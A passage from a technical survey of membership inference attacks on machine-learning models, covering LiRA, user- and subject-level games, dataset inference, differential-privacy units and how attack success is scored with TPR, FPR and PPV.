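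Hayes and colleagues say that their results set an upper limit on what weaker attacks can achieve. That holds only if LiRA makes good use of what the model reveals, and Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, found that it doesn't always. LiRA normally reduces a text to one loss, but a language model gives a separate loss for every token, and these losses are correlated. When Rossi and colleagues modelled them jointly, they detected up to 87.5 times as much memorisation at an FPR of 0.01%. They tested a small language model trained from scratch and a larger fine-tuned one, so the gain might be different for the models in the Hayes study. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) reports that longer texts also help, with attacks starting to work meaningfully at around 10,000 tokens. Earlier results on identically distributed data had stayed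 below an AUC of 0.6.

### Can an attack prove that a model was trained on a text?

Authors and publishers who sue AI companies would like to use membership inference as evidence that a model was trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that it can't serve as such evidence for ordinary texts and commercial models. A convincing proof needs a low false positive rate, and nobody outside the company can establish that rate.

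They define the false positive rate using what amounts to a fixed-record-and-dataset game. Many models are trained on the company's dataset with the disputed text removed, and the rate is the share of these models for which the test would still classify the text as a member. To measure it, the author would need the rest of the company's data, its training method and enough computing power to train large models many times.

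The false positive rate for a disputed text is how often the test answers "member" for models trained without that text. It is usually estimated by running the test on other texts that the company can't have used, but the rate for those texts can differ. Suppose that models trained without the disputed text have a loss of 0 on it half the time and a loss of 1 otherwise, and always have a loss of 1 on the other texts. A test that answers "member" when the loss is below 0.5 would never flag the other texts, so its false positive rate would appear to be zero, even though it is 50% for the disputed text.

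The other texts may also differ from the disputed one, just as later non-members differed from members in the benchmarks. Researchers can try to correct for the differences, but Zhang and colleagues think the resulting tests apply to few cases and seldom detect anything. Another proposal is to compare a published article with the author's unpublished drafts. But other people quote and discuss the published version, so a model may predict it better than the drafts even if the article itself was not in the training data.

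Zhang and colleagues' solution is for the author to supply the randomness. Before publishing an article, a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to it. Later it computes the suspected model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If there are N possible numbers and the newspaper claims a match only when the real one is among the k lowest, then

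FPR ≤ k/N.

If the real number had no influence on the model, the model's ranking doesn't depend on which number the newspaper drew. At most k of the N numbers can be among the k lowest, so a random draw lands there with probability at most k/N. With a billion possible numbers and k = 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data or train any models.

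Zhang and colleagues also accept randomised watermarks, which work on a similar principle, and data extraction, in which the model reproduces a long passage of the text. They assume that a model would almost never reproduce such a passage if it hadn't trained on it.

Random numbers and watermarks must be added before publication, so they can't help with a book already in circulation. The guarantee covers only false accusations. A model may train on an article without learning its number well enough for the test to detect it, and the modest AUCs in the Hayes study suggest that this could be common for text a model sees once. If other websites copy the article with its number, a match shows that the model trained on some copy, not necessarily the newspaper's own page. Extraction has the same limitation, since Liu and colleagues found that a model can also learn a passage from near-copies. For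 a copyright claim, proof that the model trained on some copy may be enough.

One could reply to Zhang and colleagues that well-matched controls, which Cooper and colleagues rely on, can serve the same purpose as random numbers. The newspaper guarantees that its random numbers match by drawing the real one from the same set as the alternatives. Anyone who uses existing texts instead has to argue that the controls match, and the history of the benchmarks shows how easily such arguments fail.

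The objection applies much less to a company that audits its own model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes such audits, in which the owner plays both challenger and adversary, from an outsider's claims about a finished model. The owner can set aside a random sample of its data before training and measure how often an attack wrongly flags those records, which gives a valid average false positive rate for the model. Even the owner would have to retrain the model without a disputed text to find the rate for that text.

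## Records, users and subjects as targets

If a hospital's training set has one record per visit, a patient who came 25 times has 25 records in it. An adversary usually wants to know whether the patient is in the data, and finding any one of the 25 records would show that. Salem and colleagues point out that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR are another reason to define a game about all of an individual's data. Most studies still test single records, according to the overview in *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026).

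A game about one record can badly understate the risk to a patient who has 25 similar visits in a hospital's training data. Removing one visit hardly changes the model, which may still make it obvious that the patient was treated at the hospital. To measure that risk, the challenger has to include or leave out all 25 visits together.

### Two games about a person

Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond*, define a user-level game. It draws people first and records second. A "meta-distribution" produces a distribution for each person, and that distribution produces the person's records. The target is a fixed collection S*, such as all the emails of one employee. With b = 1 for a member (the paper uses the reverse), a round runs as follows:

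1. The challenger flips a fair coin to get b.
2. The challenger draws m − 1 people from the meta-distribution and a collection of records from each.
3. If b = 1, the challenger adds S*. If b = 0, it draws one more person and adds that person's records instead.
4. The challenger trains a model on all m collections. The adversary receives S*, queries the model and guesses b.

This is the fixed-record game with a person's collection in place of the record.

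The adversary in this game holds the very records that may be in the training set, which is a lot to assume. Someone who wants to know whether a company trained a model on a colleague's emails probably has some emails from that colleague, but not necessarily the right ones. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, therefore define a subject-level game, in which the adversary knows only the distribution that the person's records come from. In the version by Salem and colleagues, two steps differ from the user-level game:

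- If b = 1, the challenger draws fresh records from the target person's distribution D* and adds them to the training set. If b = 0, it adds another person's records.
- The adversary receives D* and never sees the records that the challenger drew.

In practice, the adversary has a sample of other records from the same person instead of D* itself. Suri and colleagues' version of the game either includes the person's data or leaves it out, whereas Salem and colleagues replace it with someone else's.

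Salem and colleagues class this game as distribution inference, along with the property inference in the mixture game. A coin flip determines which of two distributions the training set is drawn from, one with the target person in the mixture and one without, and the adversary must guess which was used rather than whether a particular record was included. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the aim is still membership, because the two distributions differ only in whether the person takes part.

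An adversary can succeed in the subject-level game only if people's data distributions differ. If everyone's records come from the same distribution, the coin has no effect on the distribution of training sets, so even an adversary who sees the entire training set can do no better than guess. In the user-level game, the same adversary can win by checking whether the training set contains S*.

An upper bound on the advantage in the user-level game also applies to the advantage in the subject-level game, provided it holds for every collection the person might supply. This is because an adversary who has S* and also knows D* can ignore S*, and so can do at least as well as one who knows only D*.

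### How evidence adds up over records

Many weak signals about one person can add up to a strong one. Suppose an attack gives each record a score with a standard deviation of 1, and training on the record raises the average score by d. As with the published averages, the best advantage from one record is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, which is 0.08 when d = 0.2. If the adversary adds up k independent scores, membership raises the sum by kd, while the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √k. The two cases are therefore d√k standard deviations apart, and

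Advantage = 2Φ(d√k/2) − 1.

For 25 records, d√k is 1 and the advantage is 0.38.

For the hospital that published 400 averages over 10,000 records, the advantage for a typical record was 0.08. If a patient has 25 records whose deviations from the mean are unrelated from visit to visit, the formula gives an advantage of 0.38. If the patient's values are the same at every visit, all 25 records push the averages in the same direction, so the shift is 25 times that of one record, or 5 standard deviations, and the advantage is 0.99. A patient with a stable chronic illness is therefore much more exposed than one who comes in with a different complaint each time.

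Pooling helps less when the scores share their errors. Some people's writing is easy for any language model to predict, so all of their texts score too high together. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the separation is

d·√(k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

With ρ = 0.1, the 25 records give an advantage of 0.21 instead of 0.38, and no number of records can bring it above 0.25.

Pooling texts could help attacks on language models a lot, because a single text reveals so little. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compares 18 attacks on a benchmark that matches members and non-members on three characteristics and checks the non-members against the training text. The best attack has an AUC of 0.68. Pooling the scores of 25 texts would raise that to 0.99 if the scores were independent and normally distributed.

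### Attacks with a person's own records

Mahloujifar and colleagues tested the user-level game on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. If a paper about membership inference is in the training text, "membership" and "inference" move closer together. Their adversary trains shadow embeddings with and without the target's emails, picks up to 50 pairs of neighbouring words whose distance changes most reliably, and measures those distances in the embedding under attack.

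The target embedding was trained on 10,000 public emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The attack was right about 90% of the time. It did better with larger collections but had some success even when S* was a single email. It also worked when the adversary trained its shadow embeddings on another company's emails.

The "users" in this test were random selections of Enron emails, so they all had the same distribution. As described above, nobody can win the subject-level game in this extreme case. The attack must therefore have detected the particular emails, and the result is little evidence about an adversary who has only other emails by the same person.

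In a harder test, the researchers hid the embedding behind a spam filter that returned only "spam" or "not spam". They trained the embedding on the emails of 30 employees of the company Avocado, and the filter on Enron emails. The attack's accuracy was 65% when the target collection had 10 sentences and 79% when it had 1,000. When they trained both the embedding and the filter on the same emails, these figures rose to 77% and 91%.

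They also trained a model to predict the next word in the emails of 50 Avocado employees, and tested the attack on those employees and 50 others. The attack called an employee a member if the model completed any of that person's telltale word pairs. It caught 82% of the members but also wrongly flagged about 40% of the non-members. Because one completed pair is enough, a longer list of pairs makes it easier to flag someone by chance. When the list included every pair in a person's emails, the attack flagged everybody.

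### Attacks with other records by the same person

Suri and colleagues studied federated learning among organisations, such as hospitals that share patients. They used images of digits and letters handwritten by 3,500 people. Half of the people were members, and they spread the members' images across 16 simulated organisations. They trained on half of each member's roughly 140 images and kept the rest for the attack. The adversary counted how many of a person's images had a loss below a threshold, which it set using people whose membership it already knew.

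The attack correctly inferred membership for 82% of people without access to any of the training images, an advantage of roughly 0.64. Access to the exact images improved the attack only slightly. The adversary needed to know the membership of about five people to set the threshold well, and the attack already worked after two rounds of training, before the model had overfitted.

The same attack was only 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on a model that predicts the next letter in Shakespeare's plays, with each character treated as a "person". Suri and colleagues suggest that the characters all use letters in much the same way. This fits the theory, but the attack reached only 51% even with the exact lines from the training set, so the model seems to have retained little about any character.

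Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on language models fine-tuned on users' texts. Their adversary has m texts by the target that were not in the fine-tuning data, and computes

score = (1/m) · Σ log(p_θ(x_i)/p_ref(x_i)),

where p_θ(x_i) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to text x_i, and p_ref(x_i) is the probability under a reference model, here the same model before fine-tuning. A high score means that fine-tuning made the person's writing easier to predict. The attack trains no models of its own. The results for a model with 125 million parameters were:

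| Data | What counts as a user | Number of users | Median texts per user | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Sender | 136 | 279 | 0.88 |
| News articles | Website | 2,839 | 87 | 0.66 |
| Reddit comments | Username | 5,194 | 144 | 0.56 |

Kandpal and colleagues explain the order with an upper bound on the average score. The bound is α·χ² if the model has perfectly learned the mixture of all users' distributions and the reference model has perfectly learned the mixture without the target. Here α is the target's share of the fine-tuning data, and χ² measures how much the target's writing differs from everyone else's. Enron senders have a large α, and their emails contain distinguishing names and signatures. Even a short signature can make a user easier to detect. When the researchers inserted the same ten-token phrase into every comment by a Reddit user, the AUC rose from 0.56 to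 0.65.

More texts helped the adversary, but far less than independent texts would have. On news articles, the AUC was 0.62 with one article and 0.68 with 50. Fifty independent normal scores would have given an AUC above 0.98. A correlation of about 0.4 between scores from the same website would explain the shortfall, so the first few articles contained most of what the adversary could learn.

The experiment also suggests that developers can miss overfitting if they validate a model on new texts by the same users whose data they used to fine-tune it. As fine-tuning went on, the model's loss on new texts by these users kept falling, while its loss on other users' texts rose. The gap between the two losses had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with the attack's success. A model ten times larger had the same gap and was no easier to attack.

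These results apply to fine-tuning, where the data sets are small and training often passes over them several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) and *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) report that fine-tuned models leak far more about membership than pre-trained ones. In pre-training on web text, most people's α is close to zero.

### What a guarantee for one record gives a person

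Differential privacy for single records also protects groups of records, but the protection weakens as the group grows. Suppose a training algorithm satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1 for a change of one record. The factors for the single changes multiply, as in the mixture game, so the guarantee for a person with ten records is only ε = 1. The DP bound on the adversary's advantage rises from 0.05 to 0.46. Any δ also grows, here to about 16 times its value for one record. For a person with 100 records, ε is 10 and the bound is 0.9999, which is almost no protection.

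A published ε therefore means little unless the developer also states the privacy unit, which is the amount of data whose change the guarantee covers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that the pre-training of VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, protects sequences of 1,024 tokens. If a blogger's posts fill 50 of these sequences, the blogger's guarantee has an ε 50 times as large as the stated one. The paper's own fine-tuning on Wikipedia protects whole documents, as a stand-in for cases where each document belongs to a different person. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects prompts.

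Under user-level or subject-level differential privacy, two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in one person's data, so the usual bounds apply to the user-level and subject-level games. The subject-level game is covered even though it is a form of distribution inference, because the coin flip changes only one person's data, whereas in the mixture game it could change every record in the training set.

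The algorithm that Suri and colleagues tested is a variant of DP-SGD. It averages the gradients of each person's records in a batch before clipping and adding noise. Someone with 70 images can then move the model no further in one step than someone with a single image. They compared three privacy units, all with ε = 4:

| What the guarantee covers | Accuracy of the attack | Accuracy of the model |
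|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 91.9% |
| One image | 73% | 85.1% |
| All of one person's images | 65% | 81.5% |
| All of one organisation's images | 51% | 41.0% |

In federated learning, the "user" is often the participating organisation or device, so papers in that field may call a guarantee for either one user-level. That guarantee stopped the attack but ruined the model. Protecting each person instead of each image lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and reduced the attack's advantage from 0.46 to 0.30. At ε = 4, even the guarantee for a person permits an advantage of up to 0.96, so the proof alone would not have ruled out a much stronger attack.

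Kandpal and colleagues applied differential privacy to single Enron emails, and the attack's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.65 at ε = 2 and to 0.68 at ε = 32. For a sender with 279 emails, ε = 2 per email adds up to ε = 558, which is too weak a guarantee to explain the drop. The drop probably came partly from the models learning less, since fine-tuning without differential privacy matched the loss of the ε = 32 model after only a third of one pass through the data. The TPR at an FPR of 1% doubled at ε = 2, from 4.4% to 8.8%, but with 136 users in total, that is a difference of about three people.

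A simpler defence is to cap the number of records per person, which also limits how far ε can grow. For the news data, Kandpal and colleagues created artificial users, each with a phrase that appeared in all their articles. The attack's AUC against these users fell from 0.77 with 100 articles each to almost 0.5 with five. A cap works only where there are enough people to make up for the lost data. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could provide user-level differential privacy for large language models. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) has since applied it to fine-tuning.

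### Whole collections as targets

The target can also be an entire dataset. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) wanted to help companies prove that a competitor had stolen their model or training data. In their game, the coin flip determines whether the suspect model derives from the owner's dataset or from an independent one. The owner may reveal up to a fixed number of its training records, and must either claim theft, with a false positive rate below a chosen limit, or call the result inconclusive. A model copied by querying the owner's model counts as derived from the dataset, even if it was never trained on any of the dataset's records.

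Testing all of an owner's records together is easier than testing one record, as an analysis of a simple linear classifier shows. The signal from each record shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the training set grows, but pooling all n records multiplies it by √n. The two effects cancel, so the owner's chance of success does not depend on n. In an example with 50,000 records, a test on one record is right about 53% of the time, while the pooled test is almost always right. On CIFAR-10, ten images were enough to detect most kinds of theft with 95% confidence, and a model trained on separate data was not flagged.

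*LLM Dataset Inference* applies the idea to authors who suspect that a company trained a language model on their work. It compares the suspect texts with texts from the same distribution that the model can't have seen:

1. Compute the scores of 52 membership attacks for every text.
2. On part of the texts, fit a linear model that combines the scores to separate the suspect texts from the unseen ones.
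3. Apply this combination to the remaining texts and test whether the two groups have different averages.

On the largest Pythia model, with 1,000 texts from each group, the test detected the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. Comparisons between two sets of unseen texts produced no false positives, but with only 20 comparisons, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

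*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that this method requires individual attacks that do better than chance and unseen texts from the same distribution, which the owner may be unable to get if the original source no longer exists.

### Style, topic or participation

Suri and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues both compared participants with other people from the same source. Unless the split favoured one group, a distinctive style is equally common in both groups, so the average results are unlikely to come from pooled scores that reflect how people write, or what they write about, rather than whether they took part. Style still helps reveal who took part, because the model predicts a participant's new emails better after learning that person's habits. Kandpal and colleagues distinguish this from authorship attribution, which matches texts to authors and involves no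 model.

The objection is much stronger when the claim is about one person, because the average false positive rate may not hold for that person, just as it may not hold for a disputed text. Suppose two colleagues write their reports from the same template, and a company fine-tunes a model on the reports of only one. The attack will probably flag both, and it would be wrong nearly every time about the colleague whose reports were not used.

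Dataset inference is even more exposed, because it compares two collections of text and attributes any difference to training. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tested it under conditions that should have favoured it. They shuffled one blogger's posts on related topics and split them into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group and used the other two as the suspect texts and the unseen texts. The model had trained on neither, but the test wrongly reported training in all five versions of the experiment, each time with a p-value of 0.002 or less. A classifier given only the text could barely tell the two groups apart (AUC between 0.52 and 0.59).

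Zhao and colleagues blame differences in topic between posts. They cut each post into 5 to 25 passages, and passages from one post share a topic, so a test that treats the passages as independent overstates the evidence. With 25 passages per post and a correlation of 0.1 between their scores, the true standard error is about 1.8 times the assumed one, and a test designed for a 5% false accusation rate has a rate of 19%. Shared errors limit what an honest adversary gains from pooling, and they also produce false confidence when the adversary ignores them. An author could exploit this by supplying unseen texts that differ from the suspect ones.

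To get unseen texts for comparison, Zhao and colleagues train a text generator on part of an author's work and have it complete passages from the rest. Because generated text still differs slightly from real text, they train two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text and serves as a blind baseline, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. They conclude that the model was trained on the author's work only if the scores improve the classification. They report high detection with few false positives, but the test depends on the text-only classifier picking up every difference between real and generated text that affects the membership scores.

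In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) avoid that dependence by using random strings that are already in the data. They apply the random-number test that Zhang and colleagues proposed for newspapers. Web pages and code contain many such strings, including shortened links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes (strings that programs compute to identify files). Anyone can generate more in the same format, so style and topic can't explain why a model assigns a higher probability to the real string. Nobody has to plant the strings before publication, so the test also works for models that already exist. If an auditor compares each of 20 strings in a collection with one generated alternative, a model that wasn't trained on the collection has about a one in a million chance of assigning a higher probability to the real string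 all 20 times.

Rossi and colleagues report no false positives on Pythia and OLMo models whose training data is known. The test suits collections of code and technical discussions best, because a novelist's chapters or a patient's letters seldom contain a hash.

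## How success is scored

Researchers most often score an attack by its accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members, which carries the same information as its advantage. Carlini and colleagues object that two attacks with the same accuracy can pose very different dangers. Suppose attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest, while attack B is right about any given user with a probability of 50.05%. Their accuracy is the same, since

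0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005.

Attack B is practically useless, but attack A settles the question for one user in a thousand.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of error the same weight, although adversaries often care about only one. Someone who uses membership inference to pick genuine training records out of a model's output can tolerate missing some of them, but every false positive adds a fake to the collection. The loss-threshold attack is 60% accurate on CIFAR-10, but it does no better than chance at any false-positive rate (FPR) below 20%. An earlier attack with only 53.5% accuracy did better at low FPRs.

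The AUC has a similar weakness because it averages over all FPRs, including those above 50%, where the verdicts are of little use. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, the offline version of LiRA had a lower AUC than a single loss threshold (0.556 versus 0.600) but identified more than 30 times as many members at an FPR of 0.1%.

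Carlini and colleagues want researchers to report the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR) and to plot the whole curve of TPR against FPR on logarithmic scales, which make the low end visible.

### Skewed priors

A fair coin makes half of the targets members. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, consider this unrealistic in most cases where being exposed as a member would harm someone. For example, if a hospital trains a model on patients admitted during an epidemic, the non-members may be everyone else in the city. Their game is the same as the average-case game, except that the coin gives b = 1 with probability p, the prior.

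In this game, the target is a member that the adversary calls a member with probability p · TPR. It is a non-member that the adversary calls a member with probability (1 − p) · FPR. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of "member" verdicts that are correct, is therefore

PPV = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR).

Take an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1%, which is close to LiRA's result on CIFAR-10, and let the adversary test 10,000 candidates:

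| Share of candidates who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

The formula is simpler when written as odds:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

A "member" verdict from this attack multiplies the odds of membership by 100, so prior odds of 1 to 1 become 100 to 1, and prior odds of 1 to 99 become about even.

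Du and colleagues derive a matching rule, under which the adversary should answer "member" only if the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p. That threshold is 99 when p is 1%. The hard image used earlier to explain LiRA had a likelihood ratio of about 55, so its probability of being a member is 98% if half of the candidates are members and 36% if 1% are. They think this helps explain why recent studies focus on low FPRs.

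Differential privacy limits the PPV as well. When δ = 0, the TPR is at most e^ε times the FPR, and the bound that Jayaraman and colleagues prove implies

PPV ≤ e^ε/(e^ε + (1 − p)/p).

At ε = 1, this is 73% when half of the candidates are members and 2.7% when 1% are.

Jayaraman and colleagues give an example with ε = 5, an FPR of 1% and 100 non-members for every member, where differential privacy allows an advantage of 0.98 but a PPV of only about 0.5. They compare this PPV to a coin toss and conclude that the advantage grossly overestimates the threat. But a randomly chosen candidate in this pool has only a 1% chance of being a member, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison. A positive verdict raises that chance about fiftyfold, which could do serious harm if membership reveals a disease.

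Their experiments make a better case for the PPV. They trained neural networks on 10,000 shopping records and varied the number of non-members among the candidates. Besides two older attacks, they tested two of their own. Merlin adds slight random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises, since training tends to leave the loss near a low point at each training record. Morgan also requires the record's loss to lie between two thresholds. The highest PPVs were:

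| Attack | Ten members per non-member | Equal numbers | Ten non-members per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 96.5% | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Classifier trained on shadow models | 94.9% | 73.4% | 33.1% |
| Merlin | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| Morgan | 100% | 98.0% | 97.5% |

For the loss threshold and Merlin, the advantage hardly changed with the prior. Ranking the attacks by advantage also nearly reverses their order by PPV. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the loss threshold's advantage could reach 0.62, while Morgan's was 0.001 at its highest PPV. Morgan therefore flagged only roughly ten of the 10,000 members, and its high PPV comes from a handful of verdicts on each of five models. With ten non-members per member, no attack on models trained with differential privacy had a PPV above about 17%, compared with 9% for flagging people at random.

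### Reporting rates or PPV

Carlini and colleagues prefer the true positive rate and false positive rate to the positive predictive value because the share of members in the population is often unknown. The two rates don't depend on that share, so researchers can compare attacks without agreeing on it. But an adversary or a court needs to know how far to trust a verdict, and the two rates alone aren't enough to determine that.

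The prior depends on what the adversary knows. Someone who picks names from a city directory might start at 1%. A former employee who knows that the target was treated at the hospital, but not whether the record was used for training, might start at 50%. With the attack from the first table, a "member" verdict on the same model would leave the first adversary at even odds and the second almost certain. The hospital therefore can't summarise its risk with one PPV, but if it publishes the two rates, anyone can calculate the PPV for a prior they consider plausible. A PPV is incomplete without the TPR, since an attack that flags one member and nobody else has a PPV of 100%.

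This calculation assumes that the non-members the adversary tests resemble those used to measure the FPR. The epidemic example violates that assumption because the game draws non-members from the same distribution as the patients, whereas most people in the city were never ill. Their records may be easier to rule out as members, or the attack may confuse illness with membership, as in the game with several hospitals. A researcher who wants the PPV for a city needs to measure the FPR on a sample of the city's population.

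### LiRA against better-trained models

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* makes the attack harder in three ways. The priors are skewed, the developer takes ordinary precautions against overfitting, and the adversary sets its threshold using only its reference models. For each configuration, the researchers trained 256 models on random halves of a dataset and attacked each one using the others.

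They compared three ways of training. The first copied the original LiRA experiments. The second added standard measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training images and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The third also started from a model that had already been trained on a large public image collection. The table includes the loss ratio, which is the average loss on new data divided by the average loss on training data. The TPRs are for thresholds set on the target model itself:

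| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting, pre-trained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting, pre-trained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
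| Purchase-100 | Original | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Purchase-100 | Less overfitting | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

The precautions reduced accuracy little or not at all, and pre-training improved it. The original CIFAR-10 models are only about six percentage points more accurate on training data than on test data, which doesn't suggest bad overfitting, but their loss ratio of 71 shows that they are extremely confident on the training images. Across 41 configurations, a higher loss ratio was associated with a higher TPR, so a developer can use the ratio as a warning sign without running any attack.

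The drop on CIFAR-10 is somewhat smaller if the adversary uses the best version of LiRA. A variant that assumes every record's scores have the same spread identified 3.5% of members when the developer limited overfitting and 0.8% when the developer also used pre-training.

The next table gives the average PPV on CIFAR-10 for the standard version, with the threshold set on reference models:

| Training | Intended FPR | PPV, 1% members | PPV, 10% members | PPV, 50% members |
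|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Less overfitting | 0.001% | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| Less overfitting, pre-trained | 0.001% | 49% | 71% | 91% |
| Original | 0.1% | 51% | 92% | 99% |
| Less overfitting | 0.1% | 22% | 73% | 95% |
| Less overfitting, pre-trained | 0.1% | 5% | 37% | 84% |

The researchers conclude that individual "member" verdicts from attacks on well-trained models are weak evidence, and that people LiRA flags can plausibly deny membership. They don't claim that a moderate PPV removes the risk, since an adversary could investigate the flagged people further.

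### Who sets the threshold

To report a TPR "at 0.1% FPR", a researcher who knows which records are members usually adjusts the threshold until 0.1% of the non-members exceed it. The adversary in the game doesn't know which records are members, so it must choose a threshold another way. In the work of Jayaraman and colleagues, it trains a model on similar data and chooses the threshold that works best there. In the LiRA study, it takes the median of the thresholds that would suit its reference models.

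When the researchers instead set the threshold on the target model's own records, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%, the PPV was 100% for every model and every prior. This result is an artefact of the sample size. Each CIFAR-10 model had 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of 25,000 is a quarter of a record, so the threshold had to exclude every non-member. A new non-member would still score higher than all 25,000 about once in 25,001 tries, an FPR of 0.004%.

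The PPVs are also imprecise for thresholds set on reference models at this level. For a typical model trained with less overfitting, one false positive among the 25,000 would lower the estimated PPV at a 1% prior from 100% to about 36%.

The results at an intended FPR of 0.1% are firmer, and on average they hardly depend on whether the threshold is set on the target model or on reference models. With thresholds set on the target model, the PPVs at a 1% prior would be about 51%, 22% and 5% for the three kinds of training, almost the same as with reference models. The prior and the quality of training therefore account for nearly all of the fall in PPV at this intended FPR. With thresholds from reference models, however, a few well-trained models had an FPR far above the intended one.

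An adversary could probably avoid many of these failures. It can control the FPR using known non-members alone, and fresh records from the population will do. Ye and colleagues set the threshold of their population attack this way. LiRA would also need reference scores for the fresh records. An FPR of 0.001% would take at least 100,000 fresh records, but 0.1% would take only a few thousand.

*DIME*, an August 2026 attack on image generators, gives the adversary more help. In its formal game, the adversary gets the target, a limited number of queries and access to the data distribution. The accompanying description of the attacker adds calibration data, which may include known members and non-members of the target model's training set. The adversary can use these labels to choose its threshold and other settings, but they don't reveal whether the challenge point is a member. *DIME* describes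 this as standard for attacks on image generators. One of its scores is the best accuracy over all possible thresholds, which amounts to the highest advantage any threshold gives on the test records.

The LiRA study rejects calibration on the target's training data because it would reveal everyone's membership in it. That objection is too strong for an adversary who knows only a few members. A patient may know that their own record was used, for example, and Suri and colleagues needed only about five people whose membership they knew to set a good threshold. But an adversary who needs thousands of labelled members is closer to an auditor than to an outsider, and scores from a game that supplies those labels should not be compared directly with scores from a game without them.

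### Verdicts that change between training runs

The LiRA researchers also tested whether the attack flags the same records after the developer retrains. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, with different random seeds and 256 models per run. For each run, they listed the records that LiRA correctly identified as members in at least one model, at an intended FPR of 0.001%. On average, two lists together contained 2,142 distinct records and shared 954. All 12 lists together contained 4,833 distinct records, of which only 367 (7.6%) appeared in every list. Changes to the training settings reduced the agreement further.

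The figure of 7.6% is low partly because agreement among 12 lists is a demanding requirement. The average list had about 1,550 records, of which 62% were also on any given second list and 24% were on all 12. But no record was on all 12 lists when the researchers applied stricter criteria, counting only records that were exposed by at least 64 of the 128 models trained with them and that caused no false positives.

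The researchers ranked records by the gap between their typical likelihood ratios in models trained with and without them. These rankings were steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of repetitions. Two lists of the 500 highest-ranked records shared 330 on average, and 134 records appeared on all 12 lists. About 90% of the records that dropped out of the top 1% stayed in the top 6%.

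An auditor who wants to find vulnerable records should therefore rank them and protect a generous share from the top, instead of relying on one list of verdicts. The fixed-record game suits this purpose better than a game with one released model because it already averages over retraining. The researchers acknowledge that the instability doesn't make an already released model any safer.

### Batches of targets and adaptive adversaries

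The single-target game does not specify whether the adversary may train reference models after it sees the target. Du and colleagues introduced their batch game partly to settle this. The challenger first gives the adversary access to the model and later sends the whole batch of targets, so the rules can specify what the adversary may train before and after the batch arrives.

An adaptive adversary may train reference models after it receives the targets, so it can include each target in some models and leave it out of others, as the standard version of LiRA requires. A non-adaptive adversary must finish training before it receives the targets. Its data almost certainly don't contain them, so it can observe only how models behave without them. Carlini and colleagues call the adaptive attack "online" and the non-adaptive attack "offline". Du and colleagues avoid those names because computer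 scientists normally use "online" for a method that answers queries as they arrive, which is what the non-adaptive adversary does.

How much an adversary gains from judging targets together depends on the batch size. On MNIST, the cascading attack of Du and colleagues had a TPR of 2.10% at an FPR of 0.1% when it received all 60,000 targets together, 1.70% in batches of 1,000 and 1.23% with one target at a time. The largest batch included the model's entire training set, which few outsiders could assemble. A result from a batch game is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and the share of members in the batch.

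Du and colleagues measured LiRA in both settings. They also designed a non-adaptive attack, PMIA, which estimates how a target would score as a member from the scores of similar records that the adversary did train on. The TPRs at an FPR of 0.1% were:

| Data | LiRA, adaptive | LiRA, non-adaptive | PMIA, non-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.23% | 0.30% | 1.01% |
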